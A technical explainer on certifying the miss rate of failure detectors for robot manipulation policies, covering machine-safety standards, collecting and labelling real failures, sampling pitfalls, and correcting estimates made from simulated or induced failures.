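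This is a sensible way to measure misses, but it makes precision look much better than it would be on a robot that rarely fails. When 58% of rollouts fail, alarms raised at random have a precision of 58%. Podolinsky and colleagues certify precision bounds of 58% to 71% for VLA-TuG on LIBERO-X, so the lowest bound equals the precision of random alarms.

Using odds, we can convert a detector's precision from one failure rate to another. In one setting on familiar tasks, about 90% of VLA-TuG's alarms came from rollouts that failed (odds of 8.7 to 1). The odds of failure in the test set were about 1.4 to 1, so an alarm multiplied them by roughly 6.4. On an arm that fails in one of every 50 rollouts (odds of 1 to 49), only about 12% of the same detector's alarms would come from failed rollouts.

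The conversion assumes that the false-alarm and miss rates stay the same from one policy to another, which may not be true. A policy that fails in most rollouts probably also succeeds less smoothly, so its successes could trigger more alarms than a better policy's would. Its failures may also be cruder and easier to catch. Papers that report both error rates and the number of failures at least let readers redo the calculation for their own robot.

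### When the missing bound matters for safety

Podolinsky and colleagues call the false-alarm rate an operational metric and the true-positive rate a safety metric. False alarms also affect safety, since operators who have learned to ignore alarms will ignore real ones too. But the distinction explains why a guarantee on false alarms can be enough for some uses of a detector and irrelevant to others.

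The missing bound matters most when the detector is part of the argument that a robot may work near people. Suppose an arm attempts 10,000 rollouts a month, and in 10 of them it fails by flinging a part towards the place where a person stands. If the detector stops the arm in time in 80% of these cases, two parts a month still fly towards the person, compared with all ten if it never stops the arm in time. Success-only calibration can't rule out the second possibility, so a cautious engineer has to plan for ten and make a safety argument that holds without the detector.

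Another barrier can let engineers judge the risk without knowing the detector's miss rate. Suppose a fixed screen stops 999 out of 1,000 flying parts, whether or not the detector notices the failure. A part would get past the screen about once in eight years if the detector caught nothing, and about once in 42 years if it caught 80%. The miss rate still changes the risk by a factor of five, but the engineers may find the screen sufficient on its own. Without the screen, their judgment would depend on the unknown miss rate.

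Machine-safety practice already favours such barriers. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2022), the final draft of the current ISO 13849-1 standard for safety-related control systems, sets out the order in which designers should reduce risk. They first make the machine inherently safer, for example by limiting its force, then add safeguards, and finally tell users about the remaining risks. A failure detector with an unknown miss rate can supplement these measures, but it doesn't justify omitting any of them.

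The missing bound is more serious when failures are irreversible, because engineers can't safely let failures happen and learn from them. If an arm puts cubes in the wrong tray, they can let it run, count the mistakes that raised no alarm, adjust the threshold and move the cubes back. If it handles surgical instruments or hot liquids, the first miss they count may be an injury. Timing also matters more here, so the relevant number is the early miss rate, and even an alarm before the failure onset must leave the arm enough time to stop.

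When alarms only save time, the guarantee on false alarms is much more useful, because it limits the main source of loss. Suppose a false alarm wastes 20 seconds and a caught failure saves a minute that the robot would have spent on a hopeless attempt. In the running example, the 49 false alarms waste about 16 minutes over 1,000 rollouts. A detector that catches 16 failures roughly breaks even, and one that catches none loses the 16 minutes. The engineers therefore know roughly how much time they could lose by trying the detector, though they don't know whether it will help.

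The bound also matters less when people use alarms to choose recordings for review or for retraining the policy. With 80% of failures caught, reviewers would find 16 failures by watching 65 recordings instead of 1,000. With a useless detector, they would find about one failure in 50 recordings and soon notice the problem. The main risk is that the four missed failures all involve the same mistake. The retraining data would then lack examples of it, and the retrained policy would probably keep making it.

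### How a low miss rate can hide a harmful failure mode

Even a known miss rate can mislead if it averages over different kinds of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted the LIBERO-X failures into ten modes. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 37% of the failures, and pressing the right button or knob without effect for 1.5%, or about 19 failures.

A detector that missed all 19 button failures and caught every other failure would have a miss rate of 1.5%, lower than almost any published result. But if the button switches off a hotplate, the detector would give no protection against the failure most likely to start a fire. A guarantee that the average miss rate is below 10% would still hold, because button failures make up only 1.5% of all failures.

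A detector's miss rate can be much higher when each failure is weighted by the harm it does. If a button failure does 100 times as much harm as any other, then in every 100 failures, button failures account for 1.5 × 100 = 150 units of harm and all the others account for 98.5. The detector with a 1.5% miss rate, which misses the button failures, would leave about 60% of the harm undetected.

A small test might never reveal the problem. If 1.5% of failures are button failures, a random sample of 20 failures has a 74% chance of containing none, and even a sample of 100 has a 22% chance. On the real arm used by Podolinsky and colleagues, failed grasps made up 57% of failures, while acting on the wrong object made up only 1.2%, or three rollouts. A miss rate measured there would mostly reflect how well the detector catches failed grasps.

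Engineers therefore need to decide which failure modes could hurt someone and test those separately. VLA-TuG also predicts the failure mode after an alarm, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three modes it ranks as most likely, perhaps by stopping the robot or handing over to a person. This could help operators respond to a detected failure, but VLA-TuG makes no prediction for modes that don't trigger an alarm.

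### Diagnostic coverage in machine-safety standards

Engineers who design emergency stops and guard switches have long used a quantity that resembles one minus the miss rate. They call it diagnostic coverage, and they use it to describe how well a system's automatic self-tests find dangerous faults, such as a relay stuck in the position that keeps a motor running. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry, gives the definition from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems: the "fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures" that results from automatic diagnostic tests. As a formula,

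diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures.

If a circuit fails dangerously ten times in a million hours and its self-tests would detect six of those failures, its diagnostic coverage is 60%. The formula doesn't include false alarms, so a self-test could stop a healthy machine every hour without changing the circuit's diagnostic coverage.

ISO 13849-1 divides diagnostic coverage into four bands, which Keyence's *PL Parameters*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, lists as follows.

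| Band | Dangerous failures detected |
|---|---|
| None | below 60% |
| Low | 60% to below 90% |
| Medium | 90% to below 99% |
| High | 99% or more |

The coverage band a system needs depends partly on its design. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), explains the requirements for two types. Category 2 systems rely on periodic tests of the parts that carry out the safety function, and each part needs at least low coverage. Category 4 systems must keep working even when undetected faults accumulate, and calculating how often they fail dangerously requires high coverage.

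By analogy, a robot failure detector that catches 80% of dangerous failures would fall in the low band. A detector calibrated only on successes could fall in any of the four bands, and its 5% false-alarm limit wouldn't help determine which. Both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 quantify the share of dangerous failures detected, which calibration on successes alone doesn't establish.

The standards also address the timing and averaging problems. According to DGUV, a Category 2 system must either run its tests at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or test when the function is needed and still prevent the hazard. An alarm raised after the cup has hit the floor would fail the second condition. In Category 4, designers must still account for the 1% of dangerous failures that 99% coverage leaves undetected. They may disregard such a failure only if it is so improbable that it has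 no practical relevance, and they must document and verify that judgement. A detector that missed every hotplate failure could hardly meet this requirement, whatever its average miss rate.

The analogy is limited because diagnostic coverage concerns faults in the safety system itself, and a policy can drop a cup while every relay, cable and sensor works. A failure detector meant to stop the arm whenever the policy made a dangerous mistake would more naturally count as the safety function. Diagnostic coverage would then describe how well self-tests find a broken camera or a faulty brake, and the detector could still miss policy failures even if all its hardware worked. ISO also lists diagnostic coverage as only one of several factors that determine how often a safety function fails dangerously, alongside component reliability and faults that disable several parts at once.

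An 80% catch rate in a robotics paper doesn't qualify a detector for a rating under ISO 13849-1. The standard also sets no maximum miss rate for learned detectors. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

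## Collecting and labelling real failures

If a policy fails in a fraction π of its rollouts, collecting m failures to measure a detector's miss rate takes about m/π rollouts on average. Supporting a 95%-confident claim that the miss rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 failures. The arm in the running example fails 2% of the time, so collecting 59 failures would take about 2,950 rollouts on average. Having a 95% chance of collecting all 59 would take about 3,600.

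The table assumes two-minute rollouts and a 40-hour week, which gives 1,200 rollouts a week.

| Failure rate | Rollouts for 59 failures | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590 | half a week |
| 2% | 2,950 | 2.5 weeks |
| 0.5% | 11,800 | 10 weeks |
| 0.1% | 59,000 | 49 weeks |

A better policy makes its detector harder to certify because it produces fewer failures to test the detector on. Updates make this worse, because the old policy's failures may not resemble the new one's. If the engineers retrain every four weeks, an arm that fails 0.5% of the time produces only about 24 failures between updates.

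The detector also matters less when the policy is better. An arm that fails in 0.1% of rollouts and has a detector that catches no failures will have one unnoticed failure per 1,000 rollouts. This is the same rate as an arm that fails in 2% of rollouts and has a detector that misses 5% of failures.

Research policies fail much more often than the arm in the running example. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a VLA on a real arm and recorded 62 failures in 160 rollouts with cubes and 58 in 160 with kitchen objects. The arm in the running example would need about 3,000 rollouts to produce as many failures as either set.

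### Where real failures come from

Ordinary deployment logs contain the failures most like those a detector will face, provided somebody finds out how every rollout ended. If people save recordings only after an alarm or a complaint, the log omits failures that both the detector and people missed. Suppose an arm fails 20 times and the detector misses eight. If people notice only four of the eight, the log contains 16 failures and the estimated miss rate is 25% instead of 40%. When an alarm stops the robot, the log also doesn't show how the rollout would have ended.

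Evaluation runs have more reliable outcome labels because someone is watching, but their mix of tasks is artificial. Podolinsky and colleagues ran each of their eight real tasks 49 or 50 times, whereas a working robot might spend most of its day on one of them. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each task's miss rate by its expected share of failures in deployment, if they have enough failures from each task.

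Earlier versions of the policy fail more often, so collecting failures from them takes fewer rollouts. A version that fails 20% of the time would give 59 failures in about 295 rollouts. But its failures may be cruder than the new version's. Suppose the detector misses 2% of gross fumbles and 50% of subtle mistakes. If gross fumbles make up 80% of the old version's failures but only 20% of the new version's, the detector misses about 12% of the old failures and 40% of the new ones. Retraining can also shift the scores of failures, as it does for successes.

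Ma and colleagues show how much failures can depend on the policy. On the same simulated tasks, one VLA commonly repeated unsuccessful grasps, another more often swung its arm about, and a third frequently stopped moving. Failures collected from earlier policies are therefore better suited to training a detector or discovering what can go wrong than to certifying the detector's miss rate on the current policy.

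Pooling recordings from many robots shortens the wait for failures without changing the policy. Fifty arms that each fail 0.1% of the time would together produce about 60 failures a week. But the pooled miss rate is an average across the fleet, and one arm with a dirty camera could have a much higher miss rate. A single badly maintained arm could also produce most of the failures.

Engineers can also seek out difficult conditions that occur naturally, such as poor light or a crowded table. Suppose an arm does 10% of its rollouts in dim light, and fails in 11% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2%, and dim light accounts for 55% of its failures. By running the arm only in dim light, the engineers could collect 59 failures in about 540 rollouts. If the detector misses 10% of failures in dim light and 50% elsewhere, its overall miss rate is 28%, so the dim-light result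 alone would greatly underestimate it.

Park and colleagues varied the starting positions of the robot and objects but didn't interfere during rollouts, and they say the resulting failures reflect the policy's genuine deployment behaviour. The failures did arise naturally, but a deployed policy would meet other objects and layouts, and operators would probably not deploy one that fails in more than a third of its attempts, as this one did.

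Some robots can set up the next attempt themselves. Xu and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wang et al. in which a robot collected about 2,000 trajectories this way in roughly two hours, partly to obtain more failures. Xu and colleagues consider this hard to scale. The robot averaged 3.6 seconds per trajectory, whereas 2,000 two-minute rollouts would take 67 hours even with instant resets. Self-resetting also requires failures that the robot can undo, such as a dropped cube but probably not spilled paint.

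### Sampling rules

Engineers should decide when to stop collecting failures before they see how the detector performs. Suppose the true miss rate is 20%, and they check failures one at a time. They stop when they have at least ten failures and an observed miss rate of 10% or lower, or when they reach 50 failures. They then have about a 43% chance of ending with an observed miss rate of 10% or lower. If they always collected 50 failures, the chance would be about 5%. Stopping at the 59th failure or after 3,000 rollouts is fine because neither rule depends on the alarms.

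Engineers should also keep every failure that happens under the conditions they want to certify. If the detector misses 12 of 60 failures and they discard six of those misses as atypical, the estimated miss rate falls from 20% to 11%. There may be a good reason to exclude a rollout, such as a visitor unplugging the robot, but engineers should write down the exclusion rule beforehand and apply it whether or not an alarm sounded.

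Each recording needs a note of the task, object, robot, lighting, session and policy version. Without these details, engineers can't reweight the results for a different mix of work or tell which failures share a cause.

Failures with a shared cause carry less information than their number suggests. If a worn gripper pad makes an arm drop five cups in one afternoon, the detector will probably catch all five or miss all five. For m failures in sessions of k failures each, the effective number is

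m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two failures from the same session. With 60 failures from 12 sessions of five and ρ = 0.5, the estimated miss rate is only as precise as one from 20 independent failures. A certificate that assumes independence needs a stricter approach, such as picking one failure at random from each session, which leaves 12.

### How wrong outcomes distort the miss rate

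The success-or-failure label matters most because it determines which rollouts count towards the miss rate. Suppose an arm fails in 20 of 1,000 rollouts, and the detector catches 16 of those failures and raises alarms in 5% of successes. The table shows the effect of a few wrong labels.

| Labelling error | Failures counted | Misses counted | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 | 20% |
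| 10 ordinary successes labelled as failures | 30 | 13.5 on average | 45% |
| 10 fumbled successes, all with alarms, labelled as failures | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| 3 missed failures labelled as successes | 17 | 1 | 6% |

Mislabelling 10 of 980 successes as failures is an error rate of only about 1%, but those 10 make up a third of the 30 rollouts labelled as failures. Correcting them takes little work, because a person needs to check only those 30.

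Failures labelled as successes are harder to find. They also tend to make the detector look better, because the detector and the person or program assigning the labels can both miss a mistake that looks normal. If reviewers rechecked 100 randomly chosen successes in the last case, they would have about a 28% chance of finding any of the three hidden failures. A check that doesn't rely on the robot's cameras, such as counting the contents of each bin at the end of the day, could find all three.

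### Labelling failure modes and onsets

Separate miss rates for dangerous failure modes require mode labels, and early miss rates require onset labels.

Podolinsky and colleagues got both kinds of label from Gemini, Google's multimodal AI model, in three passes over each failed rollout. The first pass used the whole video to identify the failure mode and its approximate onset. The second used a slowed-down clip around that time to narrow the onset to a single frame. The third produced a description a few words long for each three-second stretch, such as "reaching for mug", and they used these descriptions in training. The labels cost about one cent per failed rollout, so labelling 59 failures would cost about 60 cents. Collecting that many failures at a 2% failure rate would take nearly 100 hours of robot time.

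Podolinsky and colleagues don't report a comparison with human labels, but Park and colleagues checked a similar method. They asked GPT-5.2, a multimodal model from OpenAI, for the earliest frame showing an irreversible mistake or clearly unrecoverable behaviour. Four machine-learning researchers then reviewed 76 failed rollouts and agreed with 90.7% of its onsets, allowing for small differences in timing. All four agreed on 75% of the rollouts. These results are encouraging, but the reviewers saw GPT-5.2's answer marked in the video, and people may accept a plausible answer that they wouldn't have chosen. The test would have been stricter if they had marked the onset before seeing the answer.

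Small errors in the labelled onset can change the results considerably. Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset later by one second and by two seconds, without changing the detectors, and recalculated the share of failures caught early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. On unfamiliar tasks in one simulated benchmark, a two-second shift raised this average from 36% to 53% for STAC and from 48% to 55% for their own detector, VLA-TuG. On the harder LIBERO-X benchmark, VLA-TuG gained only about two points and a version of SAFE about four. On the real arm, VLA-TuG's lead was so small that a one-second shift put SAFE ahead.

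Podolinsky and colleagues didn't try moving the onsets earlier, which matters more for safety. A later onset can only turn late alarms into early ones. If the labels are already two seconds too late, the reported early miss rate is too low, and only an earlier shift would show by how much. Engineers should also check where the labels place the onset for slow robots. When a robot behaved sensibly but ran out of time, they put the onset at the end of the rollout, so an alarm at any point counted as early.

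Detectors may not need onset labels for training. Park and colleagues train Hide-and-Seek from outcomes alone. They push the highest score in each failed rollout above the highest score in successful ones. They then treat the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score as the onset, and push the average score after the onset above the average before it. Using onsets identified by GPT-5.2 instead raised balanced accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 83.4% to 83.6% with one VLA and from 89.2% to 92.4% with another. Engineers with little money for labelling could therefore reserve careful onset labels for the failures they use to measure the early miss rate.

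### Labelling only the uncertain rollouts

When people label onsets by hand, they can save time by concentrating on the rollouts most useful for training. Ma and colleagues first train their detector without human labels, using signs such as inconsistent action chunks and unusually large movements. The detector gives each step a failure probability p, and they calculate its uncertainty as

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

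which is highest at p = 0.5. They average this over each rollout and ask people to label the steps of the rollouts with the highest averages. This came to roughly 14 to 22 rollouts per VLA. With one VLA on unfamiliar tasks, the resulting detector scored a failing step above a normal one 90.5% of the time, compared with 78.3% when they chose the rollouts at random.

Labelling the rollouts that the detector is uncertain about is a good way to choose training data but a poor way to estimate the miss rate. Suppose that out of 100 failures, the detector confidently catches 70, is uncertain about 20 and catches half of them, and confidently misses 10. The true miss rate is 20%, but the 20 uncertain failures alone would give 50%. The sample would also leave out the 10 failures that the detector confidently classifies as normal, such as an object placed neatly in the wrong bin. Engineers need a separate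 random sample to estimate the miss rate.

### Dividing failures between training, calibration and testing

Every failure used for training is one fewer for certifying the miss rate. If engineers use 60 of 100 failures for training, 20 for calibration and 20 for testing, and the detector catches all 20 calibration failures, they can claim with 95% confidence only that it misses at most 14% of failures. A detector that learns its score from successes, such as FAIL-Detect, leaves all 100 failures for calibration and testing. Training on failures might still be worthwhile if it improves the score enough, but with few failures the engineers may not be able to show the improvement.

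Podolinsky and colleagues used 65% of their rollouts on familiar tasks for training, 15% for choosing which version of the detector to keep, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing. On LIBERO-X, this gave them 92 to 120 failures for calibration. On the real arm, the policy failed more often than it succeeded, so each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes, too few in most runs to certify limits on both error rates. Park and colleagues had 120 real failures for training and testing, but set their thresholds from successes alone.

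Testing can often take the smallest share of the failures. A certificate from the calibration failures is valid if its assumptions hold, so the test set is mainly for checking those assumptions. Failures from a later week or another site are better for this than a random tenth of the same recordings. Engineers should also keep all failures from one session in the same set. Otherwise, the detector may train on three cups dropped because of a worn gripper pad and be tested on two more dropped for the same reason, which can inflate its test score.

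Calibrating on failures that the detector has trained on makes the miss rate look too low, because a detector usually recognises its training examples more easily than new ones. Using the calibration failures to choose between finished detectors is less harmful, because engineers can correct for it. To choose among five detectors and still have 95% confidence in the result, they can require 99% confidence for each. This raises the number of failures needed to certify a 5% miss rate, with none missed, from 59 to 90. At a 2% failure rate, the extra 31 failures take about 1,550 rollouts. Choosing among 20 detectors would take 117 failures. The engineers must fix the list of detectors before looking at these failures.

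Once failures have been used for calibration or testing, they can move into the training set for the next version of the detector. They can't then return to calibration or testing, so each new version needs fresh failures for its certificate.

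## Using simulated or deliberately induced failures

Engineers who can't wait for real failures can make artificial ones, either by interfering with the robot or by running its policy in a simulator. In one project described below, a simulator produced about 200 failures per task within hours, whereas the arm in the running example would need about 10,000 rollouts, or eight weeks, to fail 200 times. But a miss rate measured on artificial failures applies to real ones only if the detector scores both kinds the same way.

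### Interfering with the robot

The simplest way to cause failures is to make the task harder. Xu and colleagues moved a camera, Podolinsky and colleagues blocked one, and a person can pull an object away while the robot is working. The policy then makes its own mistakes, so its actions and internal activations are those of a real failure, though in an unusual scene. Engineers can't choose which mistake the policy makes, and it may succeed anyway.

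*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* induced most of its failures by interfering more directly. Overriding the gripper command made the robot drop a ring or lose its hold on tissue. Adding a constant sideways bias made the arm drift, and giving simulated needles and rings a velocity made them slip. Other interventions included holding tissue in place so that the robot couldn't pull it back, putting an extra needle in the scene, drawing blood droplets on the camera images, and repeating old frames to imitate a frozen camera.

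An override reliably produces the chosen failure, but the events leading up to it may be unrealistic. A policy that drops a ring without an override may have gripped it badly first, and a detector could react to the bad grip. Forcing the gripper open during a good grasp removes that warning and could add an artificial one, such as a mismatch between the policy's command and the gripper's movement.

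The wrist-camera detector missed a smaller share of induced failures than natural ones, but this may have more to do with the kinds of failure than with how they arose. None of the study's 20 kinds includes both natural and induced failures. Among grasping and holding failures, the detector missed 2 of 60 natural ones and 1 of 30 induced ones, or 3.3% of each. Nine of the 11 natural failures it missed overall were misalignments, which the researchers never induced. A fairer test would compare natural and induced failures of the same kind on the same task.

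### Scripting failures in a simulator

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) uses a failure generator called FailGen to train a vision-language model to recognise and explain failures. FailGen takes a successful demonstration in a simulator, stored as a series of keyframes (the main poses the arm moves through), and alters it in one of seven ways.

| Failure | What FailGen changes |
|---|---|
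| Incomplete grasp | leaves out the command to close the gripper |
| Slip | opens the gripper shortly after it closes |
| Wrong position | shifts a keyframe sideways, forwards or vertically |
| Wrong rotation | turns a keyframe to the wrong angle |
| Missing rotation | stops the gripper from turning |
| Wrong order | visits the keyframes in the wrong order |
| Wrong object | moves the keyframes to a different object |

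FailGen tries these changes at every keyframe and uses the simulator's own success test to find the ones that make the task fail. It produced about 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks. Duan and colleagues trained two models on them. The larger one judged success correctly in all 130 examples that FailGen generated in a second simulator, but in only 64% of examples from a real arm. The tasks differed too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of simulation alone. Still, a perfect score on generated failures didn't predict the result on real ones. Duan and colleagues also note that the model's explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data.

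Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Guardian* when they trained a vision-language model only on simulated failures. The model's accuracy rose from 65% to 82% on other simulated failures, but its average across three real-world test sets fell slightly, from 71% to 69%. Adding failures made from recordings of real robots to the training data raised that average to 82%.

Pacaud and colleagues made those failures by changing the written instruction so that it no longer matched a recording of a correct action, or by replacing the last image with the first, as if the robot had achieved nothing. They did not change the robot's movements. This works for a model that compares images with an instruction. But a score that ignores the instruction would be the same for the altered recording as for the original success.

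Scripted failures are also unsuitable for detectors that monitor the policy. In FailGen, a script moves the arm, so SAFE has no policy activations to read and STAC has no overlapping action chunks to compare. Engineers would need to run the policy itself in the simulator.

Pacaud and colleagues compared their mix of failures with an actual policy's on 92 tasks and found the two similar. But that policy also ran in the simulator, so the comparison doesn't show how often each kind of failure happens on a real robot.

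### Running the policy in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular robot and its surroundings. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) made theirs by Gaussian splatting, which fits many small, soft-edged blobs of colour to photographs of a scene so that a computer can draw it from new viewpoints. Each twin took 100 photographs and about 20 minutes to make.

They ran the policy in the twin with objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30°. They also injected random noise and pushed the robot towards situations on the border between success and failure. About 40% of the roughly 500 rollouts per task failed. Concentrating on borderline cases helps a model learn where failures begin, but it also makes the mix of failures different from that in ordinary use.

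TAIL-Safe learns from these simulated rollouts to predict the lowest safety margin in the rest of an attempt. When the prediction falls below zero, it corrects the policy's next action instead of just raising an alarm. In tests on a real arm with displaced objects, the policy succeeded in 20–25% of attempts on its own and 100% with TAIL-Safe, with 50 attempts per task in each condition.

Simulated failures would be less reliable for measuring a miss rate. Ahmed and Begum report that the digital twin had predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures they saw in reality. The twin copies the scene's appearance and geometry but doesn't model contact accurately. If a detector missed 1% of the failures that the twin reproduced and all the others, it would miss about 9% of real grasp failures.

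In the abstract on the conference website, Ahmed and Begum call success "guaranteed" within the set of situations that TAIL-Safe classifies as safe. In the full paper, they claim only empirical assurance, and only while conditions stay within the range the twin covers.

### Changing the scene or the instruction

*SAFECAST* collects extra rollouts, called contrast sets, by running the VLA again after a small change, either adding distracting objects to the scene or rephrasing the instruction. In simulation with a VLA called π0, unchanged scenes gave 45 successes and 5 failures for calibration, and the contrast sets added 53 successes and 37 failures. The threshold still comes from successes alone, so the extra failures don't bound the miss rate.

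The paper measures detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of failures caught into a number between 0 and 1. Using contrast sets for both training and calibration raised F1 on a real arm from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0, and from 0.75 to 0.81 with a related VLA, averaged over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%. However, raising an alarm in every rollout would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, respectively, because constant alarms produce a high F1 when most rollouts fail.

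Adding contrast-set successes to the calibration data can also make the detector miss more failures. With another VLA in simulation and a 5% false-alarm target, doing so lowered F1 from about 0.86 to 0.81. Successes in cluttered scenes probably had higher scores, which raised the threshold. Adding more kinds of change, such as new lighting and table colours, generally produced a lower F1 than using only distracting objects and rephrased instructions. According to the paper, contrast sets don't restore the exchangeability that a formal guarantee requires.

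For training, the researchers rejected simulated rollouts whose movements were too similar to ones they already had. This adds variety, but it would distort a miss-rate estimate by underrepresenting common failures.

They also reversed the goal, telling the robot to put a bowl anywhere except on a plate, and π0's success rate fell from over 90% to between 50% and 60%. A robot that ignores "except" may put the bowl neatly on the plate, as it has done many times before. Failures like this are a good test of whether a detector takes the instruction into account.

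### When artificial failures can replace real ones

The miss rate at threshold T is P(S ≤ T), where S is the highest score in a failed rollout. If S has the same distribution in artificial and real failures, the miss rate is the same for both at every threshold.

Realistic images are neither sufficient nor necessary for a simulator to produce the right detector scores. A simulator could draw a cup perfectly but give it too much friction, so that the cup never slips slowly out of the gripper as it does in reality. If a detector uses only the force on the gripper, a crude simulator with accurate forces could be enough.

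Engineers also need to check how the detector scores simulated successes. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar images, with a threshold set from real successes, might raise an alarm in every simulated rollout because the images look artificial. Its miss rate on simulated failures would then be zero, but if most simulated successes also trigger alarms, that rate doesn't show that the detector can recognize failure. The same check works for induced failures. If engineers cause failures by moving a camera, for example, they should test whether the detector also raises alarms when the robot succeeds with the camera moved.

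These requirements matter less for training. Artificial failures that improve the detector are worth including even if their scores are wrong, because engineers can test the finished detector on real failures.

### Correcting for a known difference

Suppose the two score distributions differ by a known amount. Their total variation distance, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of scores. A miss means that the score falls in one such set, the scores up to T, so

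real miss rate ≤ artificial miss rate + ε.

If artificial failures differ from real ones only in how common each kind is, engineers can get a better estimate of the real miss rate by reweighting. They measure the miss rate for each kind of artificial failure, multiply it by that kind's share of real failures, and add up the results.

For example, suppose half of the simulated failures are drops, of which the detector misses 2%, and half involve the wrong object, of which it misses 30%. The simulated miss rate is 16%. If real failures are 20% drops and 80% wrong objects, the real miss rate is

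0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%.

The change in the mix moves 30% of failures from one kind to the other, so the total variation distance is at most 0.3, and the distance bound allows a real miss rate of up to 46%. This bound is much looser than reweighting because it doesn't use the miss rate for each kind.

Reweighting requires knowing the real mix of failure types, and it assumes that real and simulated failures of the same type have the same scores. If that holds, using 20 real failures to estimate the mix gives a more precise miss rate than counting misses among them directly. The estimated share of wrong-object failures has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which changes the calculated miss rate by only 2.5 points. A direct count would have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points.

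The distance bound avoids that assumption, but engineers rarely know ε, and estimating it takes many real failures. Even if they had 59 whose scores matched the simulated ones perfectly, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, would still allow the real miss rate to be about 16 points higher than the simulated one, at 95% confidence. If the detector caught all 59, the engineers could claim a miss rate of at most 5% at the same confidence, without any simulation.

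### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction uses the same reweighting to set a threshold. Suppose engineers want the detector to miss at most 10% of real failures on average, and a random sample of 200 simulated failures contains 100 drops and 100 wrong-object failures.

1. Give each failure a weight equal to its kind's share of real failures divided by its share of simulated ones. A drop gets 20/50 = 0.4, and a wrong object gets 80/50 = 1.6.
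2. Add up the weights, which gives 200, then add the weight of one future failure. Nobody knows in advance what kind it will be, so use the larger weight, 1.6. The total is 201.6.
3. Lower the threshold until the missed calibration failures and the future failure together have at most 10% of the total weight, or 20.16.

This leaves a total weight of 18.56 for the missed calibration failures. The threshold could miss 11 wrong-object failures and two drops, whose weights total 18.4, but not 12 wrong-object failures, whose weights total 19.2. Without the weights, it could miss any 19 of the 200 failures.

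The weights can also reflect lighting, object positions and other conditions. They are then ratios of probability densities, which engineers can estimate by training a classifier to distinguish the conditions of real failures from those of simulated ones. Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee, and very uneven weights make it depend on a few rollouts. The method also assumes that simulated and real failures have the same distribution of scores under the same conditions, so it can correct for a simulator that shows too few dim rooms, but not for one that simulates the motion of dropped cups incorrectly.

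### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Paired trials can correct for an inaccurate simulator. Engineers choose starting conditions at random from those expected in use, run all of them in simulation and repeat some on the real robot. For each pair, they subtract the simulated result from the real one, then add the average of these differences to the overall simulated result.

A miss rate is hard to estimate directly from simulation, because a rollout that fails in simulation may succeed in reality. It is easier to estimate the share of all rollouts that fail without an alarm, then divide that share by the real failure rate.

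Suppose a robot fails in half of its rollouts. In 2,000 simulated rollouts, 8% fail without an alarm. In another 200 pairs, this happens in 24 real rollouts and 16 simulated ones. The corrected estimate is

8% + (24 − 16) / 200 = 12% of all rollouts,

or 24% of failures.

If the real and simulated results agree in 188 of the 200 pairs, the 12% estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the real rollouts alone. Matching that precision without simulation would take about 320 real rollouts. But if simulated results are unrelated to real ones, the standard deviation rises to 3.1 points, so the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator.

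This correction doesn't require simulated scores to be realistic, but it needs enough real failures to measure how simulated and real scores differ. The arm in the running example would fail only about four times in 200 real rollouts, so the correction would depend on those four failures.

### Failures nobody simulated

None of these methods can correct for a kind of failure that appears in neither the simulator nor the real trials. Suppose a loose gripper pad causes 10% of real failures, and nobody thought to simulate it. There are no examples to reweight, and the ratio in weighted conformal prediction would divide by zero. If the detector misses 24.4% of the other failures, its overall miss rate could range from 22% to 32%, depending on how many loose-pad failures it catches.

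The distance bound covers these failures only if ε is large enough, and we can't tell from the simulator whether it is. Paired trials include them only if they happen during the real rollouts, and rare kinds of failure may not.

### Checking artificial failures against real ones

Engineers should set aside some real failures before they build or adjust the simulator. They should then fix the threshold and, for each kind of failure, compare the scores of real and artificial examples. The table shows what they might find with 30 real failures.

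| Failure | Artificial failures missed | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Drops | 10 of 500 (2%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Wrong objects | 150 of 500 (30%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| **All** | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

Reweighting to the real mix of failure types gives a miss rate of 24.4%, so the mix explains only part of the difference. If the detector missed 30% of real wrong-object failures, it would miss 13 or more out of 24 only about 1% of the time. The simulated wrong-object failures are probably too easy to detect. Pooling all 1,030 failures would hide this, because it gives a miss rate of 17%. Engineers should report the real and artificial results separately.

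Six real drops are too few to confirm the 2% miss rate. If the engineers adjust the simulator to match the 30 real failures, they need new real failures for the next check.

### What artificial failures can show

Artificial failures are most useful for finding blind spots. Suppose that in 1.5% of the running example's failures, the robot tries to press a button and nothing happens. Waiting for 20 of these failures would take about 67,000 rollouts, or more than a year. Engineers could produce 20 in an afternoon by disconnecting the button. If the detector missed most of them, the engineers would know what to fix.

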